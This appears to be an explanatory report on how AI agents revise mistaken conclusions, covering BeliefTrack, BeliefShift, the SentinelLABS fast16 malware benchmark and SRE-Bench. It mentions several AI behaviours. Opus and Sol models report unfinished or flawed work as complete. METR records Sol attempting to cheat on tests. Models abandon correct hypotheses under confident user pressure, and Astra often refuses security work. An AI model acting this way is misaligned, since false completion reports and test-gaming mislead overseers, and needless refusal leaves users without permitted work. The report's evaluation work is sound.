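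Equally small slips can make a model discard a hypothesis it should preserve. In one run of Rule Discovery, the evidence had narrowed the list of hypotheses to "the numbers form a mountain or a valley", meaning that the middle number is either the largest or the smallest. The model went back over an earlier triple, (9, −3, −6), and saw that its middle number is neither. It then rejected the rule, leaving itself with no hypotheses, even though the recorded answer for that triple was "no", as the rule predicts.

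#### How often models fail

In a pilot with 135 Rule Discovery problems that included irrelevant remarks, GPT-5.2 made errors on 20.0%, DeepSeek-V3.2 on 31.9% and Qwen3.5-Plus on 46.7%. The main experiments use two much smaller models. The older one, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, failed on 97% to 99% of problems of every kind. The newer one, Qwen3.5-9B, did better (the figures are failure rates in per cent, so lower is better):

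| Qwen3.5-9B | Rules: preserving | Rules: updating | Rules: filtering | Circuits: preserving | Circuits: updating | Circuits: filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 47.0 | 60.0 | 83.7 | 43.2 | 62.7 | 95.4 |
| With instructions on tracking beliefs | 49.0 | 69.0 | 81.4 | 47.4 | 63.5 | 81.4 |
| Trained on rules | 6.0 | 8.0 | 18.6 | 20.0 | 21.4 | 34.9 |
| Trained on circuits | 31.0 | 34.0 | 41.9 | 12.1 | 15.9 | 16.3 |

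Xu and colleagues used a strict scoring rule: they ran every problem three times and counted it as failed if any run went wrong. A failure rate of 60% therefore means that between 20% and 60% of individual runs failed, depending on whether each failed problem went wrong once or all three times. A list missing one hypothesis also counts as a complete failure. This standard is reasonable for someone who needs dependable answers, but the 60% figure does not mean that the model fails to update 60% of the time. The filtering figures for this model are also imprecise, because they rest on only 43 problems in each environment.

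The models were worse at preserving a correct list after more redundant turns, and worse at updating when the correction came long after the reading it replaced. That is a bad sign for investigations, where an agent may discover on the second day that it misread something on the first.

The irrelevant remarks praised a wrong hypothesis, confidently asserted one, or added time pressure. Confident assertion ("I am certain that the correct hypothesis is...") did the most harm. In one example, the correct rule was "ascending", and the new evidence, a "no" for a triple of descending numbers, was consistent with it. The user remarked that "ascending" was probably not the answer. The model started to check the evidence, stopped partway, and returned an empty list.

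#### Instructions and training

Xu and colleagues first instructed the models to keep a list of valid evidence, ignore everything else, recheck every hypothesis each turn, and restore any hypothesis whose only counterevidence had been withdrawn. The instructions helped the older model in some cases, cutting its preserving failures on circuits from 99% to 48%. For Qwen3.5-9B, they reduced filtering failures somewhat but made preserving and updating slightly worse. Since the instructions fairly summarize the correct procedure, these results suggest that not knowing it wasn't the models' main problem.

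Reinforcement learning worked far better. The model produced eight answers to each training problem, the verifier scored them, and training made answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score was the number of hypotheses that appeared in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number that appeared in either. If the correct list is {J}, then {H, J} gets partial credit of 1/2 and {H} scores 0. When Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on rules, its average failure rate across the six measures fell from 65.3% to 18.1% with partial credit, and to 31.1% when only perfect lists were rewarded.

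Training on rules also improved performance on circuits, and training on circuits improved performance on rules. The models also became better at filtering out irrelevant remarks, although the training problems contained none. So the training seems to have taught something more general than a set of number rules. It is hard to tell how much more general, since both environments have numbered turns, a fixed list of hypotheses and evidence clearly separated from everything else. The models' scores on two general tests, of school mathematics and of broad knowledge, hardly changed.

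Xu and colleagues also calculated the average difference between the trained and untrained models' internal states and added it to the untrained model's state just before it answered. On problems that only the trained model had solved, this cut updating failures by 92.3% for rules and 23.5% for circuits. The circuit figure is more trustworthy because they chose the adjustment's strength and position using the same rule problems on which they measured its effect. The untrained model seems to have had some of the needed ability but not used it reliably.

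These findings don't yet give security teams a remedy they can use, because the training requires a verifier with access to the correct list after every turn, and nobody has one for malware.

### Does the change match the strength of the evidence?

BeliefTrack's evidence either rules out a hypothesis or leaves it possible. Most evidence in an investigation only makes a hypothesis more or less likely, so a model has to change its confidence by the right amount. Ilanyan and Jain tested this with two-player poker in *Miscalibrated Belief Updates in LLM Agents under Strategic Uncertainty*. They collected 1,084 statements of belief from Llama-3.1-70B and compared them with two calculated answers, one based only on the cards and one that also applied Bayes' rule to the opponent's actions. A large bet, for example, can make a strong hand more likely.

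The model's beliefs were closer to the answer that ignored the opponent's actions, though only slightly (by 0.014 on a distance scale from 0 to 1). Its clearest error was to give poor hands, the most common kind, a probability of 17% when the correct figure was 66%. Its updates were three to six times too large, and their size had almost no correlation (about 0.06) with the size of the updates the evidence justified.

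Ilanyan and Jain call this belief inertia, a slightly confusing name for a model that revises its beliefs too far. The size of each revision stayed fixed, so an agent with this habit would react to a stray text string about as strongly as to a decrypted configuration file. The study covers only Llama-3.1-70B, which Meta released in 2024, so it doesn't show whether current agents have the same habit.

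A model's stated confidence may also differ from what it has computed. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports experiments with Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss in three games of hidden information, including a simplified poker. The researchers read estimates of the hidden state directly from the models' internal activity. These were substantially more accurate than the models' statements, so the poker figures may understate what Llama-3.1-70B had computed. But the internal estimates were brittle, and over repeated play their updates drifted away from Bayes' rule. The models also often failed to turn either the internal or the stated estimates into good moves.

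### Evidence or a wish to agree

A model that changes its answer when new evidence arrives may not be responding to the evidence. If an analyst says "I think this is ransomware" just as the agent finds code that encrypts files, the agent could switch to "ransomware" because of either the remark or the code. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) separates the two effects by comparing how often a model changes its estimate after new evidence with how often it does so after conversation alone. The Evidence Sensitivity Index is the first rate minus the second, so a model that changes its estimate in 80% of the sessions with evidence and 30% of those without would score +0.5.

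The 2,400 simulated histories concern users' opinions on matters such as health and politics. In a typical case, a user changes her mind about a medical treatment because she has read new research or because the assistant has repeatedly nudged her. The model must state what she now believes, and human annotators supply the reference answer. With access to earlier sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored +0.63, GPT-4o +0.42 and the small LLaMA-3 8B +0.19. These models are old, and tracking a user's opinions is a different task from revising one's own conclusions about a file. An investigator can still borrow the comparison by running the agent on the same evidence with and without the analyst's opinion and checking whether its verdict changes.

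BeliefTrack's filtering problems do much the same, but a user's remark never counts as evidence in them. In an investigation it may, because an analyst who says that a verdict looks wrong has sometimes seen the same malware before. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to ignore such remarks could become less responsive to legitimate corrections.

### Do the results carry over to investigations?

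The tests are easier than real investigations in several ways. BeliefTrack supplies every hypothesis, so a model never has to think of a missing one. It also labels each correction and names the reading it replaces, whereas an investigator has to notice that an old observation was wrong, perhaps because two later ones conflict. Finally, the model has to repair only a list of hypotheses, with no function names or draft paragraphs that depend on the withdrawn claim.

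The BeliefTrack tests are harder than an agent's work in one respect, because the models had to answer from the text alone, while an agent in a harness can write and run programs. A short script could store the readings, check every fault against them and retain every correction, preventing many of the errors described above. The failure rates therefore do not directly predict how often agents would fail. However, such a script helps only when someone can state precisely what each hypothesis predicts, which is rarely possible for a hypothesis like "this driver is a rootkit".

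Another limitation is that most of the detailed results come from small or old models. The 97% failure rate of Qwen2.5-7B can't be generalized to all language models. GPT-5.2, the strongest model in BeliefTrack, failed on a fifth of the pilot problems, and OpenAI has released newer models since.

An agent also chooses which evidence to look for, and a wrong belief can affect that choice. In *Evaluating Interactive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a 2026 benchmark of executable games, the model gathers its own evidence by making queries. Partway through the game, the environment corrects one earlier observation, and the model has to revise the deductions that relied on it, keep the others, and continue the search. The benchmark measures how much less often the model wins than in the same game without a correction. This is closer to an investigation than anything in BeliefTrack, though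 the game still tells the model about the correction.

A test that scores only the final answer can also miss a temporary drop in accuracy. *A Benchmark and Layered Evaluation Protocol for Evidence-Grounded Shared Belief Updating* (2026), a test for connected robots, measures the accuracy of beliefs after each new batch of evidence. In three of the formats used to represent those beliefs, accuracy fell to between 0.20 and 0.25 at the third batch, which in most cases brings the report that challenges the current belief. One batch later, it had recovered to between 0.62 and 0.81. If an agent renames twenty functions during such a drop, correcting its belief later does not automatically undo those changes.

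The closest of these tests to real security work is part of *AbductionBench*, a larger collection by Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026). The model must identify the hacking group behind an attack. It receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns, such as the group's motives, techniques and earlier incidents, and names one group after each turn, without a list of candidates. The eight models tested, including the recent GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, rarely revised their first answer as new evidence arrived.

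A model should keep its first answer if that answer was right, so rare revision is not in itself a sign of stubbornness. The test's design may also have made revision less likely. Salimi and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum where they could not switch it off. The models also had no tools, so they could not look up a group's habits if they did not already know them.

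## What does the fast16 malware benchmark test, and what did it find?

The fast16 benchmark tests whether agents can correct both a mistaken conclusion and the work they have built on it, over an entire malware investigation. Most of the controlled tests only require a model to correct its answer. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade and Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of SentinelLABS presented the benchmark on 22 July 2026 in *Sol Searching*, an article that Red Sky Alliance reposted. They turned their group's own investigation of fast16 into eight stages, in which the agent keeps receiving new files and reports that cast doubt on its earlier conclusions.

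OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the only model in the article to complete all eight stages in each of its three runs. It made serious mistakes, but repeatedly fixed the problems they had caused in the rest of its work.

### What fast16 does

The main program, svcmgmt.exe, looks like a generic wrapper for running a Windows service (a background program). According to SentinelLABS's original report, *fast16* (2026), it contains an interpreter for the scripting language Lua and encrypted Lua code that handles configuration, spreading and coordination. It also carries a driver called fast16.sys and a small library that reports new network connections.

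The driver loads when the computer starts and places itself between Windows and the disk, where it can alter programs as Windows reads them. It targets only .EXE files with the word "Intel" where Intel's compiler often left its label. It then applies 101 rules, each with a pattern of bytes to find and an action to take. Patterns can contain wildcards, so one rule can match several variants of the same code. Some rules set flags that other rules check, which lets the driver make a change in several steps.

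Most of the patterns correspond to ordinary instructions that control what a program does next, but one rule inserts a block of arithmetic that scales the numbers in three internal arrays. The altered simulation still runs but gives subtly wrong results. An engineer might notice the error by repeating the calculation on another computer, so fast16 also uses weak or default administrator passwords to copy itself across the local network and cause the same error on other computers.

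SentinelLABS now considers LS-DYNA to be fast16's target. LS-DYNA simulates crashes, explosions and the behaviour of structures (Security Affairs, *Fast16*). Public reports have linked it to Iranian research relevant to nuclear weapons. According to Reversemode (2026), an independent analysis of the function that alters the simulations, it is plausible that Iran was relying on such software around 2005.

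### Why it looks like a rootkit

An analyst who opens svcmgmt.exe sees a service with two embedded components. The code that controls how they work together is encrypted, and the driver has most of the features of a rootkit. According to longform.social, Windows XP did not require drivers to have trusted digital signatures, and malware of the period commonly used drivers to hide its files and activity. A driver that starts early, hides the names of the system functions it uses, and intercepts file access fits that description very well.

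The table of rules is the main evidence against the rootkit verdict, but it contains only byte patterns and doesn't name the target program they belong to. An analyst has to search other software for the patterns to identify that program, so the decisive evidence about fast16's purpose is outside the malware.

SentinelLABS converted the rules into search signatures and ran them on a large collection of software from the period. Fewer than ten files matched two or more patterns, and these were tools for precise engineering and scientific calculations. SentinelLABS named three likely targets: LS-DYNA 970, the Chinese building-design suite PKPM, and MOHID, which models the movement of water.

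By July, SentinelLABS had changed its mind about two of these, PKPM and MOHID. The benchmark treats both as unsuitable targets, so an agent has to reach the human investigators' revised conclusion to pass that stage.

### What models could do before the benchmark

Vitaly Kamluk, who presented fast16 at the Black Hat Asia conference, said that DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.2 Reasoning, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 had all failed to triage the malware autonomously. None got further than concluding that it was a rootkit.

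Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 were much more useful as assistants. Kamluk's original analysis took three weeks of dedicated expert work. With help from the two models, a less experienced reverse engineer could do it in 8 to 10 hours, according to Red Sky Alliance's repost. That is 12 to 15 times as fast, assuming 40-hour weeks.

This comparison calls for caution because Kamluk had to discover what fast16 was, whereas someone who repeats an analysis after its result is known can skip many dead ends. Still, the same models that failed alone succeeded when a person directed them. They could evidently do many of the individual steps, but may have lacked the judgement to abandon a plausible first conclusion.

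### How the benchmark works

Each agent receives the sample, the disassembler IDA Pro 9.3, and an isolated workspace without internet access. It therefore can't look up the April report, although the report may be in the model's training data if that data is recent enough. The harness also loads written instructions describing SentinelLABS's reverse-engineering method, so differences in prompting should not explain differences between models.

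The agent must first produce annotated databases. It renames variables, corrects data types, sorts functions into categories and recovers the hidden components. It then makes a database for each component and adds what it has learned to the main program's database. The operators must approve the result as a "gold master", a version reliable enough to build on, before the agent can trace how the program runs and write up its findings. The agent must cite specific addresses and files for every finding so that others can check it.

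This order matters for revision because the later stages build on the approved databases, including any names that rest on a mistaken verdict. The eight stages are as follows:

| Stage | New material | Conclusion under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A clean database of svcmgmt.exe and report templates | fast16 is an ordinary service with a rootkit |
| 2 | One LS-DYNA installer | The agent's account of what the rules do, which it can now test on a real program |
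| 3 | Many versions of LS-DYNA | What holds for one version holds for the others (most are not effective targets) |
| 4 | PKPM and MOHID | A program that matches some of the rules is a target |
| 5 | Components of ANSYS AUTODYN, another simulation program | LS-DYNA is the intended target |
| 6 | Public reports on fast16 | Any claim on which the agent and the published accounts disagree |
| 7 | Examples of excellent threat intelligence reports | Claims from different stages that the agent must now combine in one report |
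| 8 | New AUTODYN components | The verdict on AUTODYN from stage 5, and whatever the agent has built on it |

Stage 5 is based on a real disagreement. The security company Symantec had suggested that the intended target could be a version of AUTODYN, because of shared conventions in text strings and the effects of the patches. SentinelLABS did not have that version, so an agent has to assess a claim about a program it can't examine. A careful agent should leave the possibility open. By stage 8, the agent has finished a report and has to reconsider because of new components.

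At stage 6, the agent has to compare each outside claim with its own evidence and mark where they agree or differ. The claims come from reports by SentinelLABS, Symantec, David Albright, Ruben Santamarta and a researcher known as @rhizomaticthot. If the SentinelLABS material includes the April report, the agent will read that PKPM and MOHID are likely targets shortly after it should have concluded the opposite. An agent that deferred to the experts would then replace a correct conclusion with an outdated one.

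Several stages also penalize over-correction, which SentinelLABS calls "over-rotating". An agent that finds that most versions of LS-DYNA are ineffective targets should narrow its claim to the remaining versions rather than drop LS-DYNA altogether. The prompts for each new stage are minimal, so the agent, unlike a model in BeliefTrack, largely has to work out for itself which of its earlier claims the new material affects.

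#### What SentinelLABS scored

SentinelLABS assessed whether the model's technical decisions were sensible given the evidence available at the time (local analytical quality). It also assessed how long the model maintained that quality as the evidence, scope and reporting duties grew (investigative horizon).

An agent could, for example, read the rule table correctly on Monday but copy "rootkit" from an old note into its report on Wednesday. Its local quality would be high but its horizon short. Guerrero-Saade and Bernadett-Shapiro describe such behaviour in words instead of giving it a rank. They were looking for diligence, by which they mean thorough work that continues over time and focuses on the important questions. An agent that works thoroughly but neglects those questions is pedantic by this standard.

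Most of the models did better on local quality than on horizon, so the clearest numerical result is the number of stages each model completed, which depends on both.

### The models that did not finish

According to Red Sky Alliance's repost, which gives the fullest account of the individual runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 sometimes worked for a day or two without interruption but never got past stage 1. It repeatedly rejected edits that would have improved some count while making the decompiled code less accurate. This is a good sign, because an agent under pressure to finish could easily have raised its score with such edits.

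GPT-5.5's problem was putting the work together, and it never produced a complete package for review. Some defects always remained, such as unresolved data types, errors in how it had organised the functions, or incomplete checks between components. Neither higher reasoning effort nor using several agents at once reliably helped.

GPT-5.5 never saw the new evidence in stages 2 to 8, so this result doesn't show whether it would have revised its conclusions in response. A model could be very good at withdrawing mistaken conclusions and still fail this benchmark because it couldn't finish cleaning up a database.

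SentinelLABS ran **GLM-5.2**, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, only once, with a budget of $100. The model made a decent attempt at stage 1 and experimented sensibly. In the most severe accident SentinelLABS observed, it lost 113 embedded functions while promoting a new version of its work and had to restore them from a backup before continuing. Having a backup was good practice. One run on a small budget can't show what the model usually does.

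Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 4.8 got further, correcting technical errors and revising claims in response to evidence. In one case, an Opus model proposed that parts of the program might be related, devised a structural test of that idea, and rejected it when the test failed. This is the sort of revision an investigator wants, though it concerned a single claim.

The main weakness of these models was declaring work ready too early. After some favourable local results, they would claim a whole milestone was complete while defects were still visible. Operators had to challenge them at important points, and the models did not complete the full benchmark. Guerrero-Saade and Bernadett-Shapiro were not sure that these models were better at this work than the older Opus 4.6.

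Claiming that work is complete before it is does more harm in a long investigation than in a single task. If nobody challenges the claim, the agent starts the next stage from files it treats as settled, and it has less reason to check them when something goes wrong.

### What GPT-5.6 Sol did differently

SentinelLABS ran GPT-5.6 Sol three times, at different levels of reasoning effort, and it finished every run. But it too reported checkpoints as clean or complete when later review found significant problems, so its success can't be explained by an ability to recognize when its work was complete.

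Sol differed in how it responded once a problem came to light. It often looked for the weakness in its checking that had let the mistake through, then built something to prevent similar ones. For example, it began to record file hashes even for routine operations, which lets a later step confirm that it is using the intended version of a file. The hashes wouldn't show whether the analysis in the file was right, but they could prevent an agent from correcting one copy of a database and then continuing with another.

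#### The compatibility hypothesis

The best-documented mistake occurred in Sol's run at the "xhigh" effort setting. Sol applied the 101 rules to a larger collection of software to see what they would change. Some rules matched code in LS-DYNA, as expected, but some also matched code in MOHID and PKPM, so Sol proposed that fast16 might be a general compatibility component rather than a tool for sabotage.

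This was somewhat plausible, because legitimate software sometimes modifies other programs as they load so that they run properly. A driver that modifies several unrelated programs could be doing the same. If Sol had been right, it would have had to rewrite most of its account, including what it said about the driver's purpose and the meaning of the inserted arithmetic.

The matches were real, but Sol had inferred more from them than they supported. Many of the patterns are short and generic. One that SentinelLABS published starts with the bytes 55 8B EC, which compilers of the period routinely put at the start of functions. The rest of that pattern reserves memory and saves a few values, which is also common. MOHID, PKPM and LS-DYNA come from similar lineages of software written in Fortran, a long-established language for scientific computing, so accidental matches were quite likely.

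Sol then applied a stricter test by checking whether the matches in each program produced a meaningful sequence of modifications. They did in LS-DYNA, where the rules recognised particular locations, captured addresses, replaced code and repaired the file's internal records to fit the changes. In MOHID and PKPM, the rules produced only haphazard fragments, often because they had matched generic code from the compiler.

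This was a good test because the two hypotheses predicted different results. A general compatibility tool should do something coherent in the programs it supports, so a coherent change in LS-DYNA alone is much more likely if someone wrote the rules for LS-DYNA. The matches alone should have changed Sol's confidence very little, because a general compatibility tool and a sabotage tool with loose rules would both probably match several programs.

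Sol withdrew the compatibility hypothesis and explained the other matches as collateral risk, meaning fast16 could accidentally alter programs it did not target. Sol kept its measurements of where the rules had matched. It restored the LS-DYNA mechanism as the authoritative account and marked the abandoned branch as historical so that later work would not rely on it.

When Sol revised its conclusion, it avoided the mistakes of keeping a weaker form of the compatibility hypothesis and of discarding the measurements that had suggested it. Keeping the rejected branch, clearly labeled, is better than deleting it, because an agent at a later stage might otherwise notice the same matches and propose the same explanation again.

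Guerrero-Saade and Bernadett-Shapiro write that they made similar observations early in their own investigation, and that Sol found better grounds for the correction than they had. They also credit the correction to Sol itself, but only a full transcript could show whether an operator's remark prompted it. SentinelLABS chose this episode as the clearest example, so others may have gone less smoothly.

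### Project-scale recovery

SentinelLABS calls this pattern project-scale recovery, and says that it distinguished the completed runs from the rest. Models in every group could detect errors and revise claims. The runs that finished also repaired the parts of the project that later work would trust. As Red Sky Alliance's repost describes it, they did so in six steps:

1. Withdraw the contradicted claim. Softening its wording while still relying on it does not count.
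2. Identify every conclusion, file and test that depends on the claim (its "blast radius").
3. Repair the cause, whether this was a mistake in the analysis or a gap in quality control.
4. Carry the correction through the files that another analyst or a later stage will use.
5. Reopen those files and run a check that could prove the corrected claim wrong.
6. Separate problems that block the current conclusion from uncertainties that the agent can disclose and leave for later.

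The first two steps resemble what a truth maintenance system does, except that an agent using a disassembler often has no record of its reasons, so it has to search its files for anything that depends on the withdrawn claim.

Step 3 concerns the agent's method of investigation rather than its conclusions. An agent that has mistaken accidental matches for evidence of a target can correct its verdict on MOHID and still make the same mistake with the next program. If it also starts counting a match only when it is part of a coherent sequence, it is protected from repeating the mistake.

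Step 5 is difficult because an agent can write a check that passes whether or not its conclusion is true. As a hypothetical example, Sol could have tested the compatibility hypothesis by checking that every reported match in MOHID was really there. Every check would have passed, because the matches were real and only the interpretation was wrong. SentinelOne's *AI vs AI* (2026), an announcement for a webinar about the benchmark, mentions a similar case in which an automated verification suite reported "no failures" on an incorrect conclusion. It lists this among the errors made by models that finished, but doesn't identify the run.

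The last step keeps an investigation from going on forever. A reverse engineer can always find another variable to rename or another version of a program to test, and GPT-5.5's long runs in stage 1 suggest how an agent can do a lot of valid work without ever delivering it. The agent has to decide which open questions would change the conclusion. For example, it should report that it doesn't know whether the rules could affect an unavailable version of AUTODYN, but it can still describe what they do to LS-DYNA.

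#### Does it explain why Sol finished?

SentinelLABS's evidence supports the claim that the completed runs had project-scale recovery in common, but it gives weaker support to the claim that this recovery is why they were completed. The later stages require an agent to revise earlier work and update its files, so any run that passed them had to include successful repairs. Guerrero-Saade and Bernadett-Shapiro acknowledge that studying only the completed runs can't explain why the others didn't finish.

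GPT-5.5, for example, may have failed because it was bad at large repairs, or because it was bad at meeting the database quality standard before any large repair was necessary. To separate these explanations, testers could start every model at stage 2 with the same approved databases. They could also plant the same false conclusion in each project and count how many of the files that depend on it each agent corrects.

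### How far can we trust the results?

The benchmark covers a single, unusual piece of malware. Its purpose depends on the details of old engineering software, and SentinelLABS chose it because shallow analysis of its layers fails. Most malware that security teams see is easier to analyze, so an agent that fails on fast16 may still be useful for ordinary work. An agent that succeeds may also fail on malware that is difficult for other reasons, such as heavy obfuscation.

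There were also few runs. Sol finished all three of its runs, which is encouraging, but a model that finishes only 40% of the time would finish three independent runs in a row about 6% of the time. The Sol runs also used different effort settings, so they are not repetitions of the same experiment. The evidence on GLM-5.2 is weaker still, because it failed its only run, and a model that finishes half the time would fail a single run half the time.

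Throughout the investigations, operators released the evidence, challenged some of the agents' claims and judged whether the work was good enough to continue. SentinelLABS describes their involvement as consequential, so the benchmark measures what a model can do with expert supervision. If operators pointed out a crucial problem in one run but not in another, the results would partly reflect that difference. SentinelLABS also deliberately tested models together with their harnesses, as practitioners use them, so the results apply to those combinations.

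The judges had also done the original investigation. This gave them expertise that few others have, but their answers are still open to dispute, since they changed their minds about PKPM and MOHID. SentinelLABS could not fully settle the question in the AUTODYN stages without the missing version, so the judges had no known answer to compare with an agent's conclusion and had to assess whether its reasoning fitted the evidence.

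SentinelLABS's parent company, SentinelOne, has a commercial interest in the subject. According to Insider Monkey's *SentinelOne (S) Expands Wayfinder With OpenAI’s Newest Cyber Model*, it added tools built on an OpenAI cyber model to its services on 3 September 2026. It held its webinar on the benchmark the same day. A finding that OpenAI's models work well under expert supervision helps sell such services. The finding could still be true, and SentinelLABS did report many of Sol's mistakes, but the commercial interest is a good reason to want an independent test.

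SentinelLABS took the best candidate from the Sol run at "high" effort, refined it extensively with several models, and published the resulting databases and other files. Other researchers can check these against the malware for errors, but can't use them to judge how good Sol's work was before the refinement or how much the operators had contributed. A commenter on a SecurityWeek report, which Brownie2019 posted to a forum as *Nuclear-Sabotage Malware Benchmark Trips Up Most Frontier AI Models*, reasonably asked for scoring criteria, full transcripts and independent reproduction.

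#### Other evidence about Sol

A result from METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, suggests caution about Sol's checks of its own work. METR tried to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that it completes half the time. The estimate was 11.3 hours when METR counted Sol's attempts to cheat as failures and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes, and METR considered neither figure robust. SentinelLABS does not report any cheating in the fast16 runs, but a model that sometimes satisfies a test without properly doing the task might do the same with its own quality checks.

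Another outside case suggests that Sol is technically capable. Researchers at the security company Intezer used Sol to rebuild the source code of a backdoor that Cisco Talos attributes to the Turla group. Help Net Security's *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* (2026) reports that a comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original's 1,041 functions and rated the two programs 92.8% similar. Sol directed the work and made the engineering decisions, while another model, Kimi K3, had supporting roles.

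That task was easier in one important respect, because the agents could find many of their mistakes by comparing each rebuilt function with the original. In the fast16 investigation, no file contained the correct account of what the malware was for. Intezer's result is therefore better evidence of how well agents do local analysis than of whether they can recover from a mistaken theory.

#### The second finisher

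According to the July article, only GPT-5.6 Sol completed the benchmark. News reports at the time said the same, including Antipov's *ИИ сначала поверил в свою версию, а потом сам себя разоблачил* (2026). But SentinelOne's webinar announcement says two of six model families completed it. The article describes only four families: GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.2 and the Opus 4.x models. SentinelLABS may have tested two more families afterwards, or left some earlier runs out of the article.

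SentinelOne doesn't name the second model that finished. There is weak evidence that it was Anthropic's Mythos 5, because SentinelLABS labelled the picture in its July article "Mythos Sol". But all the article says about Mythos 5 is that it still required special clearance, and the label may just refer to two prominent models. Until SentinelLABS publishes the run, we can't say which model it was or whether it recovered from mistakes in the same way as Sol. If it came from a different developer than Sol, the ability to finish isn't limited to one company's models.

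There are no published fast16 results for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September. None of the later titles in SentinelLABS's *The Latest Threat Research and Intelligence* announces any. Astra would probably do well on the technical parts, since *Frontier AI can now reverse-engineer software binaries* (Popular AI, 2026) cites OpenAI's claim that Astra solved 88.0% of the problems in another reverse-engineering benchmark on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. That score doesn't show whether Astra would also be better at repairing a project after a wrong turn.

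#### What the runs cost

The experiments used more than 23 billion tokens in total. Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write. About 94% of them were cache reads, which are text that the provider had already processed and could reuse at a discount. In a long run, the harness sends the model much of the same context at every step, so the same text is counted many times.

The GLM-5.2 run used 267 million tokens and cost $100. At that rate, 23 billion tokens would cost about $8,600, which is a rough minimum. The actual cost was probably higher, because the leading commercial models cost more and have different discounts. A security team would need to compare the cost of running the agent, plus the hours experts still spend supervising it, with the cost of weeks of an expert's time.

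## How reliable are agents across stages and across repeated runs?

An agent that is usually right at each stage of an investigation may still rarely finish with every conclusion correct. Its chance of doing so depends on the number of stages, how many mistakes it fixes, and how many correct conclusions it replaces with wrong ones while trying to fix mistakes.

### How errors add up

Suppose an investigation has n stages, and each produces one conclusion. The agent gets a conclusion wrong with probability e, and later repairs a wrong one with probability d. A conclusion therefore ends up correct if it was right from the start (probability 1 − e) or if it was wrong and the agent repaired it (probability ed). If the stages are independent, the probability that all n conclusions end up correct is

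(1 − e + ed)^n

Agents also over-correct. If the agent wrongly drops a fraction c of the conclusions it had right, the formula becomes ((1 − e)(1 − c) + ed)^n. Here are some results for eight stages, the number in the fast16 benchmark, with an invented error rate of 10%:

| Agent | One conclusion ends up correct | All eight do |
|---|---|---|
| Never revises | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Repairs 80% of its mistakes | 0.98 | 0.85 |
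| Repairs 80% of its mistakes and drops 5% of its correct conclusions | 0.935 | 0.58 |

A small rate of over-correction does a lot of damage because the agent has nine correct conclusions for every wrong one. Revision does as much harm as good when the over-correction rate c equals ed/(1 − e), which is about 9% here. Above that rate, the agent would do better never to revise.

The independence assumption is false for most investigations because later conclusions build on earlier ones. An agent that mistakes a driver for a rootkit at stage 1 may therefore misread the driver's rule table at stage 2. Inherited errors like this affect the result in two opposite ways.

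Multiplying the average success rates of each stage can make an agent look much less reliable than it is, because one wrong idea can cause mistakes at several stages of the same investigation. An agent with a 10% error rate at each of eight stages would get all eight conclusions right in 43% of investigations if its errors were independent. In the extreme case, where one wrong idea spoils all eight conclusions in 10% of investigations and the rest have no errors, it would get everything right in 90%.

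But inherited errors are also harder to repair. The formula treats each repair as a single event, while a mistake that five later conclusions rest on needs five further corrections. If the agent makes each of these with probability 0.8, independently, it makes all five only 33% of the time. (An agent that traces them to their common cause may do better, since it can fix them together.)

To apply the model to real agents, we would need estimates of e, d and c. Existing security benchmarks provide a fair amount of evidence about e but very little about d or c.

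### SRE-Bench

SRE-Bench is the most informative of these benchmarks about both partial success and repeated runs. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how reverse engineers spent over 5,000 hours writing 19 programs from scratch, so that no model could recognise one from its training data. They compiled the programs in various ways and encrypted or disguised the code in about half of the results, which gave 262 binaries.

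Each binary comes with six tasks, which an ordinary program grades. For malware, the agent has to write a tool that cleans up six kinds of harm, such as encrypted files and a cryptocurrency miner. It earns a point for each kind only if the tool removes that harm permanently and leaves legitimate data alone. The agent has the binary and any supporting files from the start, and it gets no feedback on its score while it works.

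In the first published results, the best model was GPT-5.6 Sol. It completed 61.4% of the tasks on average, but it completed all six for only 31.5% of binaries. The table compares such figures with what independent tasks would give (all in per cent):

| Model | Tasks completed | All six: measured | All six: if independent | None: measured | None: if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43.0 | 26.9 | 0.6 | 43.0 | 3.4 |
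| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.4 | 31.5 | 5.4 | 16.1 | 0.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.4 | 82.3 | 62.2 | 3.9 | below 0.1 |

Full success and total failure are both far more common than they would be if tasks failed independently, so errors cluster. Inherited misunderstandings could cause this, but we can't tell from the scores whether they do, because there are other possible causes. Some binaries are harder than others. With everything else about the build held fixed, protection cut Sol's average from 4.69 tasks to 2.50. Some tasks also depend on one another by design. In the file-format problems, a decoder that can open the hardest archive can also open the five easier ones.

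Astra's newer results show a large improvement, but Astra often refused to work on security grounds, and only 181 of its 262 runs produced something to grade. It fully solved 149 binaries, which is 82% of the graded runs but 57% of all runs. None of the graded runs involved game programs, which were Astra's hardest category when the developers tested it without safeguards.

Malware was the hardest category for most models. The benchmark's leaderboard, Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), lists Sol as fully solving 8% of the malware binaries and 66% of the network protocol binaries. In the tests without safeguards, Astra fully solved the malware binaries in 83% to 94% of attempts, depending on the programming language.

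#### Four attempts at the same binary

Those tests without safeguards also had no budget limit, and the strongest settings made four attempts at every binary. Astra fully solved 88.0% of attempts. (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement, calls this 88.0% of tasks. Spence and colleagues count an attempt as solved only if it passes all six tasks, and by their count Astra met 97.0% of the individual objectives.)

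At least one of Astra's four attempts succeeded on 99.2% of binaries. That sounds close to perfect, but it is a figure for someone who can tell which attempt succeeded. The full breakdown is:

| Successful attempts out of four | Binaries |
|---|---|
| Four | 191 |
| Three | 33 |
| Two | 23 |
| One | 13 |
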